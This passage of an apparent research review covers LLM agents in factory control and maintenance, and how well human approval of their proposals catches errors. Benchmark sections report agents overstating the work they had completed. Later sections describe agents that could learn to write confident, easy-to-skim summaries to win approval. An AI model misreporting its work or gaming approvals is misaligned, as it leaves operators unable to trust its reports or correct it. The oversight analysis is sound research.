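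The other three studies cover faults and orders. In *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), agents learn of a fault in a simulated plant and must choose how to recover. Yuchen Xia's thesis, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, tests agents on a laboratory production system that they operate through a digital twin linked to the real machines. In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026), agents fill orders in a simulated factory.

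| Test and date | Model | Result | Comparison | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heaters, July 2025 | GPT-3.5 | Temperature off by 1.03 °C on average | 0.76 °C with a conventional controller | 34 s per decision |
| Roll-to-roll line, November 2025 | Not named | Tension error 1.04 N; 0.29 N during a speed change | 1.62 N and 1.01 N with a conventional predictive controller | – |
| Fault recovery, June 2026 | GPT-4.1-mini | Recovered in 50 of 50 runs (mixing plant) and 28 of 30 (reactor) | GPT-4o-mini: 41 of 50 and 23 of 30 | 33 s and 52 s per run |
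| Modular production, thesis of March 2026 with tests from 2023–24 | GPT-4o | 81 of 100 commands correct | Four other models: 29 to 75 | – |
| Six-module factory, October 2026 | Gemma 4 31B | 78 to 84 of 90 runs completed | Three ways of organising the agents | 163–353 s per run |

Xia, and Li and colleagues, did not include the language model's response time among their measures.

### Slow answers and wrong physics

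In Vyas and Mercangöz's tests on real heaters, the language model's average error was 35% higher than that of a PID controller, the standard automatic controller in industry. In a simulation of the same heaters, its error was almost three times as high as the PID controller's. Vyas and Mercangöz nevertheless describe the model's control as similar to that of the PID controller. GPT-4o did worse in the simulation than the older GPT-3.5. The simulation paused while the model worked out its answer, whereas a real process would keep running.

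On the real heaters, the model took 11 to 73 seconds to answer. Meanwhile, the heaters kept running at their old power, so the temperatures had changed by the time it finished. Vyas and Mercangöz found that this mismatch led to more rejected answers, which lengthened the delays. An operator who approves a proposal based on twenty-minute-old readings has the same problem, with a longer delay.

Some answers also got the physics wrong. In one case the model gave both heaters equal power although one was already hotter. In another it ignored the heat the heaters lose to the room. It predicted a temperature of 36.4 °C 30 seconds ahead, while the physical equations gave 33.1 °C. A short program solves those equations correctly, and a current model would usually write one, so these mistakes are weak evidence about agents in late 2026.

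The roll-to-roll design avoids the delay because a conventional controller drives the rollers and the language model only adjusts that controller's settings between test runs. Every adjustment first has to pass three checks in simulation:

- The motors' torque, and how fast it changes, stay within their limits.
- The line performs better than with the current settings.
- The error stays within a tolerance even if the line's properties differ somewhat from those in the simulation.

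The agent reduced the tension error from 2.36 to 1.04 newtons in two rounds of adjustment. In a second test, where the line suddenly ran ten times faster, three rounds reduced it from 1.67 to 0.29. Both results beat a conventional predictive controller, but the comparison probably favours the agent, because it could retune its controller after each run and Li and colleagues don't describe retuning the conventional one.

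The "real" line in these tests was a second simulation with different properties, including 50% more friction, although the abstract mentions a laboratory-scale line. These differences raised the error of the controller that the agent first chose from 0.38 newtons in the simulation used to design it to 2.36 newtons in the second. Li and colleagues don't report how many adjustments failed the checks, so it is hard to tell whether the checks prevented anything dangerous or the language model made few bad suggestions.

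### Known faults and surprises

The fault-recovery agents have an easier task than an operator because the monitoring software identifies the fault for them. One agent picks the state the plant should move to, using a database of the plant's equipment, limits and permitted steps. Another chooses the pumps, valves or setpoints. A simulation then tests the proposal. If the proposal fails, the agents get the reason and try again. After too many failures, a fixed safety routine takes over.

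In tests on a mixing plant with four tanks and two pumps, GPT-4.1-mini recovered from every fault, while GPT-4o-mini failed in 9 of 50 runs. (The paper's total of 51 successes in 60 runs probably includes ten runs without a fault.) When the main pump was worn, GPT-4o-mini chose the right recovery plan but also switched on the main pump. As a result, 71 of its 184 commands to switch something on were wrong. It never left out a pump or valve that it needed. An operator who reviews proposals from such an agent should therefore look for unnecessary actions, which are easy to miss when every necessary one is on the list.

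In one reactor test, a cooling valve was stuck almost closed. GPT-4.1-mini found safe setpoints in all ten runs, after about two corrections per run. GPT-4o-mini found them in four runs, and in the other six it kept making unsuitable proposals until it ran out of attempts. The simulation rejected all of these proposals before they could take effect. Vyas and colleagues conclude that feedback corrects occasional mistakes but doesn't help a model that misunderstands the fault.

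In tests from 2023, Xia's agents turned 50 requests in ordinary language into production plans, and 88% of the plans ran and achieved their goal. In later tests, the agents had to interpret a sequence of events themselves and choose the next command. GPT-4o made no mistakes on routine events but was wrong on 59% of exceptions, such as missing parts and failed sensors.

A wrong proposal can look reasonable. In one published mistake, a conveyor failed to move forward, and the agent proposed running it in reverse to clear a possible jam. The correct response was to alert the supervisor. Raters gave the agent's explanation three points out of five. Many operators would probably have accepted the proposal, since reversing a jammed conveyor sometimes works.

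The overall score of 81% depends on the share of test events that are exceptions. In a plant where one event in fifty is exceptional, the same agent would be right 98.8% of the time, but all its errors would still occur during exceptions. Plants comparing agents should therefore ask for separate scores on routine events and exceptions.

Further training on examples from the production system raised GPT-4o to 100% in both groups and raised Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, from 3% to 91% on exceptions. The improvement makes a small on-site model look far more attractive, but the training requires a representative collection of examples. Xia recommends it only where engineers can describe the range of situations in advance, and such collections often omit a plant's worst exceptions because nobody thought of them.

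### Seventeen minutes of defective products

Köhle and colleagues tested agents in a simulated factory that makes plates with up to five wooden blocks on them. A conveyor links a plate dispenser, two assembly modules, an inspection module, a recycling module and a delivery module. The researchers tried three ways of organising the agents: a central agent gives orders to an agent at each module, the module agents send each other messages, or a single agent controls everything. They ran each version on nine challenges, ten times per challenge.

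Six of the challenges involve ordinary orders, an empty magazine or a single defective block, and the agents completed 179 of 180 runs. The other three each contain a fault that no alarm indicates. On these, the central agent completed 19 of 30 runs, and the other two versions each completed 24 of 30.

The central agent did worst when the first assembly module contained only defective blocks and the second contained good blocks of the same types. Before each decision, the agent received the positions of the plates, the stock of blocks and the inspection results. It sent a plate to the first module, which inserted five blocks, and the plate failed inspection. The agent then had the recycling module remove the blocks and sent the plate back to the first assembly module.

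Recycling the plate and trying again was sensible the first time, and it is the right response in an easier challenge where one block is defective. After several failures in a row, the module itself was clearly the likely cause, but in eight of the ten runs the agent never switched to the other module. The agent's instructions, which listed which module handles each type of block and where to send a plate after inspection, may have encouraged it to keep retrying. The failed runs timed out after about 17 minutes on average.

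The inspection module worked, since no defective product was delivered. But nothing checked whether the agent was making progress. A rule that stops the line and calls the operator after three rejected plates in a row would have caught the problem within a few minutes, and it needs no AI. In the two runs where the agent eventually found the good blocks, it used 258 and 292 commands, compared with a minimum of 18.

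The single agent used the same language model and switched modules in all ten runs. The result was reversed with another hidden fault, in which one section of the conveyor reported that it had moved the plate when it had not. The central agent sent the plate around the other way in all ten runs, while the single agent did so in only four. Köhle and colleagues suggest that the central agent benefited from having little to handle except transport. Operators can't choose the better design in advance unless they know which kind of fault will occur.

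### Maintenance questions

Maintenance tests require agents to provide information and judgement rather than commands. The best known, *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), was written mostly by people who work at IBM. It has 141 questions about chillers and air-handling units in data centres, with 2.3 million sensor readings and 11 years of work orders for agents to search. In one question, the agent has to forecast a chiller's energy use. The chiller was switched off during the preceding days and its power readings were all zero, so the correct answer is that there isn't enough data for a forecast.

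GPT-4.1 did best in the main comparison, completing 65% of the tasks. It averaged 104 seconds on questions that needed one specialist agent and 218 seconds on those that needed several. When it had to write a complete plan before looking at any data, it completed only 38% of the tasks. This matters for maintenance because each finding often determines what to check next.

Smaller models were much better at reading sensors than at planning maintenance. Granite 3.3 8B, for example, completed 15 of 20 tasks about sensor data but only 2 of 36 about work orders. Patel and colleagues also found 122 cases in the agents' records where an agent overstated what it had completed. These errors are worse for a maintenance lead than obvious failures because they look like finished work.

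A language model, Llama 4 Maverick, graded the answers. Patel and colleagues chose it because it agreed with human experts more than GPT-4.1 did on a sample of 40 tasks, but it was also one of the models being tested. When they let the agents ask for clarification, Llama 4 Maverick's score rose from 59% to 66%, one point above GPT-4.1. The improvement is plausible, but the one-point lead is very weak evidence that it did better than GPT-4.1, because it graded its own answers.

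The scores also vary greatly between types of equipment. The agents completed only four of 15 extra questions about compressors in metro trains, but were almost perfect on 42 questions from a system already in use. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) reports that the benchmark has since grown to 467 scenarios, and that failures cluster in tasks that involve counting across documents or combining several sources. A question such as "How often has this gearbox needed a new bearing?" involves both. Two related benchmarks are *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), which covers recommending maintenance actions, and *PHMForge* (2026), which covers using existing algorithms to predict failures.

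### What the 2026 models can do

The best evidence on current models comes from Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026), in *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*. In September and October 2026, they gave agents data from a group of machines and two hours to write a program that diagnoses faults, estimates remaining life or measures wear. They then ran each program on machines or operating conditions that the agent had never seen. The test uses 24 public datasets, including bearings, gearboxes, milling cutters and batteries. The score is

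S = 100 × max(0, 1 − E / B)

where E is the program's error and B is the error of two simple standard methods, averaged. If the standard methods are off by 10 hours and the agent's program by 6, the score is 40.

| Agent | Score | Runs with no working program | Runs worse than the standard methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 43.0 | 0% | 8.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.7 | 1.7% | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 36.1 | 0% | 10.3% |
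| GPT-6 Luna | 30.8 | 1.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemma 4 (local) | 16.5 | 3.4% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3.6 (local) | 14.3 | 29.3% | 27.6% |

Software that automatically searches for a good prediction model scored at most 18.7, less than half of GPT-6 Astra's score. GPT-6 Astra's own designs also did better than most published methods. It programmed 20 of these methods in 30 versions, and only 6 beat its own design. Three methods with published accuracies of 99.7% to 99.9% were only 58% to 67% accurate on unfamiliar bearings, which supports the earlier warning about bearing classifiers.

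The score can't fall below zero, so a slightly bad program and a terrible one get the same score. When Chen and colleagues allowed scores down to −100, GPT-6 Astra dropped to 33.8 and Kimi K3 took the lead with 37.7. The size of an error would matter in a plant, since one badly wrong estimate of remaining life can cost more than several good ones save.

The local models, which a plant could run on its own hardware, are far behind. Qwen3.6 delivered a working program in 57% of runs without a plan, but in only 32% when it was given a written plan of GPT-6 Astra's design, mostly because it ran out of time.

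A plant may not need to run the strongest model on site. Once an agent has written a good program, that program can run beside the machine without a language model, and an engineer can test it on past failures before it is used. But the agent needs the plant's data to write a good one. GPT-6 Astra's score fell by about 15 points when it had to design the program from a description of the machine, without any readings.

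### Language models and scheduling solvers

None of these tests compares a language model with a dedicated scheduling solver on the same orders. The closest is a route-finding puzzle that Vyas and Mercangöz also used. The model is given a plant's possible states and the permitted moves between them, and has to find a route from a fault to normal operation. Scheduling is much harder, but both problems have exact rules and a best answer.

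On the largest puzzles, with 25 states and 300 moves, GPT-4o found a valid route on its first try 80% of the time and always within five corrections. It took about 4 seconds. Its routes averaged 0.45 moves longer than the shortest possible routes, which averaged 2.5 moves. A textbook search algorithm finds the shortest route every time, almost instantly.

The algorithm is clearly better for a fully specified problem, which supports designs like ProdLine CoPilot. A useful scheduling test would compare an experienced planner with a language model, both using the same solver. It would give both the same rush order and measure late deliveries, overtime and planning time.

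### What carries over to a plant

Newer models and better tools would probably remove many of the errors in these tests. GPT-4.1-mini avoided most of GPT-4o-mini's mistakes in the fault tests, and a program can do the heat calculations that GPT-3.5 and its successors got wrong. None of the five control tests used a leading model from 2026. Even Köhle and colleagues, writing in October, chose a model that fits on one workstation. Their agents' failures may reflect the limits of small models more than those of the best current agents.

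A better model helps less when information is missing or wrong. An agent can't tell that a conveyor's success report is false without comparing it with other information. GPT-6 Astra had the tools to test its programs, yet 5 of its 58 programs performed worse than the standard methods. Chen and colleagues point out that such tests can only confirm what the available data shows.

These success rates are a poor guide to how the agents would perform in a plant. Ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%. The researchers also chose the faults, and a simulation can only include faults that somebody has modelled. Two heaters with one average temperature are much simpler than a bottling line, where slowing the filler affects the labelling machine and that evening's overtime.

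The tests also leave out operators' decisions about proposals and the orders the factory has to fill. In Köhle and colleagues' factory, the operator's only task is to confirm that a magazine has been refilled. None of the five studies measured how often operators accepted a proposal or how much lost output, wear and overtime it caused. In the reactor, for example, the agents dealt with fouled cooling surfaces by reducing the inflow. This counts as a success in the test, although the reactor then produces less. On the bottling line, with an order due at 8 p.m., people would disagree about whether to reduce output in this way.

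The response times are more useful. Half a minute to six minutes is fast enough for most line-speed proposals, and certainly for part replacements and schedules. The types of error are also useful, because a plant can replay its past incidents and check whether an agent adds unnecessary actions, repeats a failed one or reports work it hasn't done.

Such a trial should count exceptions separately. Exceptions, like maintenance alerts, are too rare for a few weeks of testing to show much about how well the agent handles them, so the plant needs old records that are good enough to replay.

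## Does an operator's approval catch bad proposals?

Operators catch most bad proposals when they can quickly check them against something the AI didn't supply, and far fewer when they can't. In one experiment, factory workers at Siemens overruled 86% of an AI's wrong judgements about electronic products. Radiologists with the same kind of AI help overruled only 58% of the AI's wrong judgements about X-rays. People also reject good advice, sometimes so often that the AI would have done better alone.

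### What approval should add

Plants ask for approval partly because operators know things that never reach the agent, such as the speed below which the labelling machine jams. That only helps if the operator has worked on the line long enough to learn them. Breidenbach (2026) argues in *How Agentic AI Can Augment Human Expertise on the Manufacturing Shop-Floor* that workers should keep final approval because of their expertise. But the article, from the software company Poka, also mentions customers where workers' average tenure has fallen from 28 years to four or five over the last decade. The figure is anecdotal, but at such a plant many approvers would have little information that the agent lacks.

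Approval should also be an independent check, which requires evidence from outside the agent's data. The operator who walked over and listened to the gearbox had such evidence. If she had looked only at the vibration chart on her screen, a faulty sensor would have misled her as easily as it misled the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. On the bottling line, a generic check would be to confirm that 170 bottles a minute is a permitted speed, which would not reveal whether the gearbox is failing.

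Finally, approval makes the operator answerable for the decision. She can only answer for it if she has the authority to refuse and enough time and information to judge the proposal. Otherwise, the record of her approval mainly shows whom to blame. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) points out that a record of someone accepting something doesn't show that it was correct.

### Why people accept proposals they should reject

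*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem long before AI agents existed. Companies automate a process because a computer controls it better than the operator does, and then ask the operator to check the computer. If the computer weighs more factors than she can, and faster, she can't verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

The operator's skill also fades. Bainbridge observed that an experienced operator changes a process with few, smooth adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. An expert who spends years watching a computer can become a beginner again, yet she has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is hardest. The first people to supervise an automated plant rely on what they learned by running it manually, but their successors never get that practice.

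Requiring approval solves one of the problems Bainbridge described. Even motivated people can't keep their attention on a screen where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour, and with proposals the operator at least knows when to look. But approving proposals doesn't keep her in practice. After a year of accepting the agent's line speeds, she may no longer know which speed she would have chosen. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator.

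Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated suggestion and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They corrected fewer of the AI's errors when correcting took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. Many approval screens require extra effort to reject a proposal, because operators can accept it with one click but have to go through a form to reject it.

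Anchoring means that people's judgement shifts towards the first option they see. An operator who sees a proposed line speed of 170 may consider 165 or 180 but never think of stopping the line. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research showing that people agree with an AI more often if they see its decision before forming their own.

Alert fatigue sets in when requests arrive too often and rarely matter. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about coding agents and users' files, and found that weak review by users contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the software approve everything automatically, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Fatigue can also lead people to dismiss alerts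 instead of approving requests. In a factory, a maintenance lead who knows that 85% of alerts are false may start dismissing them all, including the real ones.

Reliance on AI also tends to grow with use. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) reports that in its authors' experiments, over-reliance increased over repeated decisions, even when the sessions were short and spread over a longer period. People could often judge the AI's advice well on easy decisions but relied on it far too much on hard ones. Operators may therefore approve bad proposals from agents like the GPT-4o one in the laboratory production test, which made all its mistakes on exceptional events.

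### Experiments with people who could overrule an AI

The best factory evidence comes from Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. They tested the whole available shift of 48 workers at a Siemens electronics factory on a copy of a real inspection job. Each worker had 35 minutes to judge 200 product images, with a picture of a faultless product for comparison. An AI scored every image from 0 (certainly defective) to 100 (certainly faultless). Randomly chosen workers saw only that score, while the others also saw a heatmap of where the AI detected a possible defect. Senoner and colleagues then ran a similar test with 113 American radiologists, who each looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays.

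| People | What the AI showed | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | Score only | 93.5% | 86.4% |
| Factory workers | Score and heatmap | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists | Score only | 72.4% | 57.7% |
| Radiologists | Score and heatmap | 82.1% | 50.8% |

Factory workers who saw only the AI's score caught most of its errors but still did worse than the AI alone, because they overruled too many of its correct warnings. They found 82.0% of the defective products, while the AI's score alone would have found 92.9%. With the heatmap, workers found 93.0%, about the same as the AI, and their overall accuracy was slightly better than the AI's. They worked just as fast, at about five seconds an image.

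The heatmap didn't help radiologists catch errors, most likely because a radiologist has no picture of the same patient's healthy lungs to compare with the X-ray. A factory worker can compare the highlighted spot with a picture of a good product and see whether a component is missing. Judging a proposal to replace a bearing is more like reading the X-ray, because no operator can see how many hours a bearing has left.

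Nurses had similar trouble in a study described in Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings*. They rated their concern about patients from 0 to 10 with an AI's help. The AI's recommendation swayed their ratings, but its explanations had very little effect. Further analysis suggested that the nurses couldn't reliably tell when the AI was right, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*. They were trying, so telling them to be more careful probably wouldn't have helped much.

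There is less evidence from control rooms. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) reports on four groups of 23 participants in a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had AI support. Such support can improve responses and reduce workload, but it may also leave people less aware of what the plant is doing. Most of the participants were chemical engineering students, with an average age of 25. They had not spent years at one plant, so they had little local knowledge to check the AI's advice against.

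Professional experience seems to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that much of the evidence for this bias came from online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by hurrying. Studies of experts doing something close to their real job found much weaker bias or none. However, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* summarises, concluded that experts are also susceptible and that training alone doesn't prevent it. Experienced operators will probably do better than the average test subject, but they may still approve some bad proposals because of automation bias.

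People may reject correct advice more often than they follow incorrect advice, the error known as automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task with AI advice. One group followed incorrect advice at a rate of 9.0% and the other at 3.9%, and both rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. Bainbridge also knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

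An operator who rejects every proposal catches all the bad ones but makes the agent useless. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore argues that a test of approvers has to measure both how often they approve bad proposals and how often they reject good ones.

### Four harmful proposals a week

Suppose an agent makes 200 proposals a week and 2% of them, or four, are harmful. An operator who catches 75% of these lets one through each week on average, and one who catches 25% lets three through. Over 50 weeks, the first operator approves about 50 harmful changes and the second about 150. If each catch is independent, the first operator catches all four in about 32% of weeks (0.75⁴).

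The other 196 proposals are good. If the operator performed like the Siemens workers who saw only a score, she would catch about 3.5 harmful proposals a week and reject about 13 good ones. Before counting her time, her approval would then be worth having only if a harmful proposal costs more than about 3.7 times as much as rejecting a good one. If she performed like the workers with heatmaps, she would catch 3.9 harmful proposals and reject only three good ones.

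Those rates are probably optimistic for a plant. The Siemens workers concentrated on one job for at most 35 minutes, while an operator reads proposals between other tasks. With 98% of the proposals good, she can also get used to accepting them over time.

The time available for each proposal matters as much as her skill. Suppose a proper check takes two minutes and catches 90% of harmful proposals, while a ten-second glance catches 20%. If she has s seconds per proposal on average, the share she can check properly is

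f = (s − 10) / 110

and her catch rate is 90% × f + 20% × (1 − f).

| Proposals a week | Review time a week | Seconds each | Checked properly | Catch rate | Harmful proposals let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 400 minutes | 120 | 100% | 90% | 0.4 |
| 200 | 200 minutes | 60 | 45% | 52% | 1.9 |
| 200 | 100 minutes | 30 | 18% | 33% | 2.7 |
| 400 | 200 minutes | 30 | 18% | 33% | 5.4 |

The two catch rates are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. If the number of proposals doubles and the operator gets no extra time, almost three times as many harmful ones get through, because there are twice as many and she checks each less carefully. Checking all 200 proposals properly takes 6 hours and 40 minutes a week, which is most of one shift. If a plant adds an agent without freeing that time, it can expect the results in one of the lower rows.

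The calculation also assumes that she picks the proposals to check at random. If she could tell which ones were likely to be harmful, she could catch many more of them in the same 200 minutes.

### Which approval designs help?

The simplest design sends every proposal through the same gate. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what this does to a tired reviewer of a coding agent's actions. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

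r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

where n is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. Up to C reviews, the reviewer catches everything. Each further review lowers the chance by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the 64% that looked riskiest let 42% through.

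This result follows from the assumed curve, and Turan did not measure it on people. It can still help a plant work out when operators have too many proposals to review. If all 200 proposals arrive in one sitting and the operator's capacity is 50, her average catch rate is 48%, so about two of the four harmful ones get through. If software instead picks 50 for her and these include three of the harmful ones, only one gets through. But if the 200 are spread evenly over five daily shifts and a night's rest restores her capacity, she should review them all, because 40 a day is within her limit.

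Matching the level of review to a proposal's impact and uncertainty saves operators' attention for the decisions that need it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft wants people to review only higher-impact or uncertain actions, and that the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic consider approval fatigue a core vulnerability. These companies sell agents, which are more attractive to buyers when they interrupt less, but the coding-agent reports support their argument.

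Reversibility is a better basis than a general risk score for deciding how much checking a proposal needs, because people agree on it more easily. Turan had three AI-simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk label 125 actions, and they agreed only moderately on which were risky. Workers on the bottling line would readily agree that a speed change is easier to undo than a bearing replacement. A small speed change could need one click, while opening the gearbox could need an inspection and the maintenance lead's approval.

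An approval step can also let the operator change a proposal. According to the Singapore Consensus, Amazon's Bedrock Agents can either ask for confirmation or hand control to the person, who adjusts the details. An operator who thinks a line speed of 170 is too slow could enter 180, which is better than having to accept or reject a poor proposal as it is.

A second approver can catch harmful proposals that the first one misses, but the benefit shrinks if each relaxes because the other is also checking. If two people each catch 75% of harmful proposals independently, together they catch 94%, and one gets through every four weeks instead of every week. If both fall to 50%, together they catch 75%, no more than one careful person. Mitchell and colleagues recommend an additional reviewer for consequential actions. This seems right as long as the second person has different evidence and doesn't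 see the first one's decision. For example, a technician with a hand-held vibration meter is a better second approver than another person at the same screen.

Requiring reasons can make people think, but it can also make them more likely to accept a proposal. Reasons for rejections can help the supplier improve the agent, as at Merck, but if only rejections need a reason, rejecting takes more effort than accepting, and the experiment with 2,784 people suggests that operators will then reject less. A plant could ask for a few words for both approvals and rejections, and only when a proposal is hard to reverse. Even then, operators may write without thinking. Bainbridge noted that operators who have to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. "What did you check at the machine?" would probably work better than "Reason for approval", because operators can't answer it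 honestly without having checked something.

Another design shows the evidence first and the recommendation afterwards, ideally once the operator has recorded her own choice. This should reduce anchoring, and it gives the plant a record of how often her first choice differed from the agent's recommendation. She may still abandon a good choice after seeing the recommendation. UC Merced's *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* describes an experiment in which people chose first and then heard a robot's random advice. When the robot disagreed, they changed their minds about two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy fell from about 70% on their first choices to about 50% on their final ones.

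An AI can influence operators even when it doesn't recommend anything. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), the system's red highlighting could still bias pilots who saw only hints about possible diversion airports. On a bottling line, a screen that shows the gearbox temperature in red and leaves out a jam at the labelling machine steers the operator towards the gearbox.

How evidence is presented also matters. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a dashboard or a language-model chat agent for three manufacturing tasks of increasing complexity. Participants found the chat agent less demanding and completed the easier tasks faster with it, but these advantages shrank as the tasks got harder. Neither group was consistently more accurate. Figliè and colleagues recommend combining chat with charts and evidence that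 people can inspect. They didn't test what happens when the agent is wrong, but a chart would at least give an operator something to compare its answer with.

Planting errors is the only one of these designs that directly measures the catch rate. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes exercises in which an organisation secretly puts mistakes into an AI's advice and checks whether people notice, much as companies send their staff fake scam emails. The organisers choose a mistake that is significant but not obvious, assess the risk, run the drill, undo any harm and debrief the participants. Anyone who misses the mistake first gets a simple warning, then training only if the problem persists.

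On the bottling line, a drill could be a proposal that cites the labelling machine's sensor as the reason to replace the gearbox bearing. The software has to block the change if someone accepts it, and the plant shouldn't run the drill while the operator is dealing with a real fault. Ten drills would usually be enough to tell a catch rate of 75% from one of 25%. Fifty would still leave a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so drills can show that the approval step is failing but are a poor way to rank operators.

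Hunter and colleagues propose drills with planted errors but haven't tested whether the drills improve vigilance. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. If the plant tells operators after each drill that the error was planted, they can avoid counting it against the agent. That probably answers most of the objection, but it doesn't remove the unease of working with a system that is sometimes deliberately misleading.

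### Thresholds that fail unnoticed

A plant that matches the level of approval to the risk has to decide which proposals need a person. Panigrahi (2026), in *The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It*, argues that plants can set this threshold too cautiously or too loosely without noticing. If it is too cautious, operators get so many requests that they approve them without reading. If it is too loose, the agent acts in conditions it wasn't trained for, and the error grows until it causes scrap, downtime or a missed order. Panigrahi proposes replacing the single threshold with three zones, in which the agent proceeds with familiar, low-risk actions, pauses for a quick confirmation of moderate ones, and waits for a full review of anything risky or new.

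The argument about the two failures is convincing. The zones are harder to apply than they look. Panigrahi would let the agent proceed on tasks where it has often succeeded before, including routine maintenance scheduling, but a plant that never examines the bearings it removes doesn't know whether the earlier replacements were successes. Panigrahi, an executive at a company that sells software to manufacturers, also cites Deloitte for the claim that only about one in five manufacturers has a model reliable enough to run unsupervised. According to TechTarget, Deloitte found that 21% of respondents have a mature model for governing AI agents, which concerns how companies manage the agents rather than how reliable the software is.

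The acceptance rate doesn't show whether an operator catches bad proposals. If four of 200 weekly proposals are harmful, an operator who rejects exactly those four accepts 98%. An operator who rejects four at random also accepts 98%, but would catch a harmful one only about once in 12 weeks. Accepting everything raises the rate by only two percentage points. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also warns that high volume can make human review ineffective long before any failure reveals the problem.

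Other measurements are more informative. Panigrahi suggests tracking how long people take over the cases they receive, and whether the cases the agent marks as uncertain are the ones that later need correcting. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether operators take longer to review more complex proposals and ask for more information when the stakes are higher. If an operator approves a speed change and a gearbox replacement in four seconds each, she isn't reviewing the replacement. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use it to judge performance. Operators who know this can make their reviews look longer by waiting before they click.

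When operators' approval fails to catch bad proposals, it can also make the agent worse. Mitchell and colleagues argue that if the supplier trains the agent on operators' approvals, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, since tired people approve those. Training the agent on what happened to the machine afterwards would avoid this, although maintenance results arrive slowly.

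### What the survey of 117 employees measured

Graul, Żarski and Mikołajewski (*Applied Sciences*, 2026) justify compulsory approval partly with a survey of 117 industrial employees, 47% of whom "stated that human oversight is irreplaceable". The survey appears to be the one in *Employees' Perceptions of Information Systems, Automation, and IoT in Production Management* (Żarski and Burczyk, 2026), since the two papers share an author, the number of respondents and the percentage.

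Żarski and Burczyk surveyed managers, specialists, machine operators, IT staff and designers at one maker of railway parts in April 2025. When asked how desirable full automation of production would be, 47% chose "Automation should support human work", 35% said it was desirable, and 18% didn't recommend it. None of these answers mentions AI, oversight or approval. Someone who wants automation to support workers might be happy for an AI to adjust a valve without approval. The paper gives the same three percentages for a question about how complex production management is, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

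The survey therefore can't show that employees want to approve an AI's actions, and even if they do, that wouldn't show that their approval works. Graul and colleagues' own test doesn't settle whether it works either. Their laboratory system requires a person's cryptographically recorded approval before any machine moves. Handling a maintenance case took 14.9 seconds, including 1.7 seconds of computing, and handling a scheduling case took 62 seconds, including about 15 of computing. The person thus spent roughly 13 seconds on the first decision and 47 on the second. The researchers ran each scenario once, which shows that the approval step works technically but not whether someone would refuse a bad proposal in 13 seconds.

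### Production targets and blame

An operator whose bonus depends on bottles per shift has a reason to reject a slower speed and accept a faster one, even when the gearbox sounds faulty. A maintenance lead judged on the number of breakdowns has a reason to accept every replacement, including the 50 a year that the plant doesn't need. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that approvers not benefit from what they approve, and that companies remove output targets that discourage scrutiny. But the person who knows a factory line best is usually also the one who has to meet its target. A plant could at least subtract the 10,500 bottles from the target when the operator accepts the slowdown.

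Fear of blame pushes operators to accept proposals. An operator who accepts a bad proposal can say that she followed the system. If she rejects a good proposal to replace a bearing and the bearing seizes, she is on record as having overridden a correct warning. If she rightly rejects a bad proposal, nothing goes wrong, so she gets no credit. BlueSky Thinking's *Workers are punished for overriding AI decisions* reports on a study led by Professor Kremer, in which workers faced penalties for overriding an AI even when their own decision was better. Fear of losing money makes people follow the AI's advice even when they expect to do better without it.

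Formal permission to refuse a proposal doesn't remove the pressure to accept it. The operators at Yokkaichi were allowed to stop the AI, but several still phoned to ask whether they could. A plant can reduce the pressure by judging decisions on what the operator knew at the time. It can also review a sample of acceptances as closely as it reviews refusals, because operators will soon learn to accept proposals if only refusals lead to a meeting with the manager.

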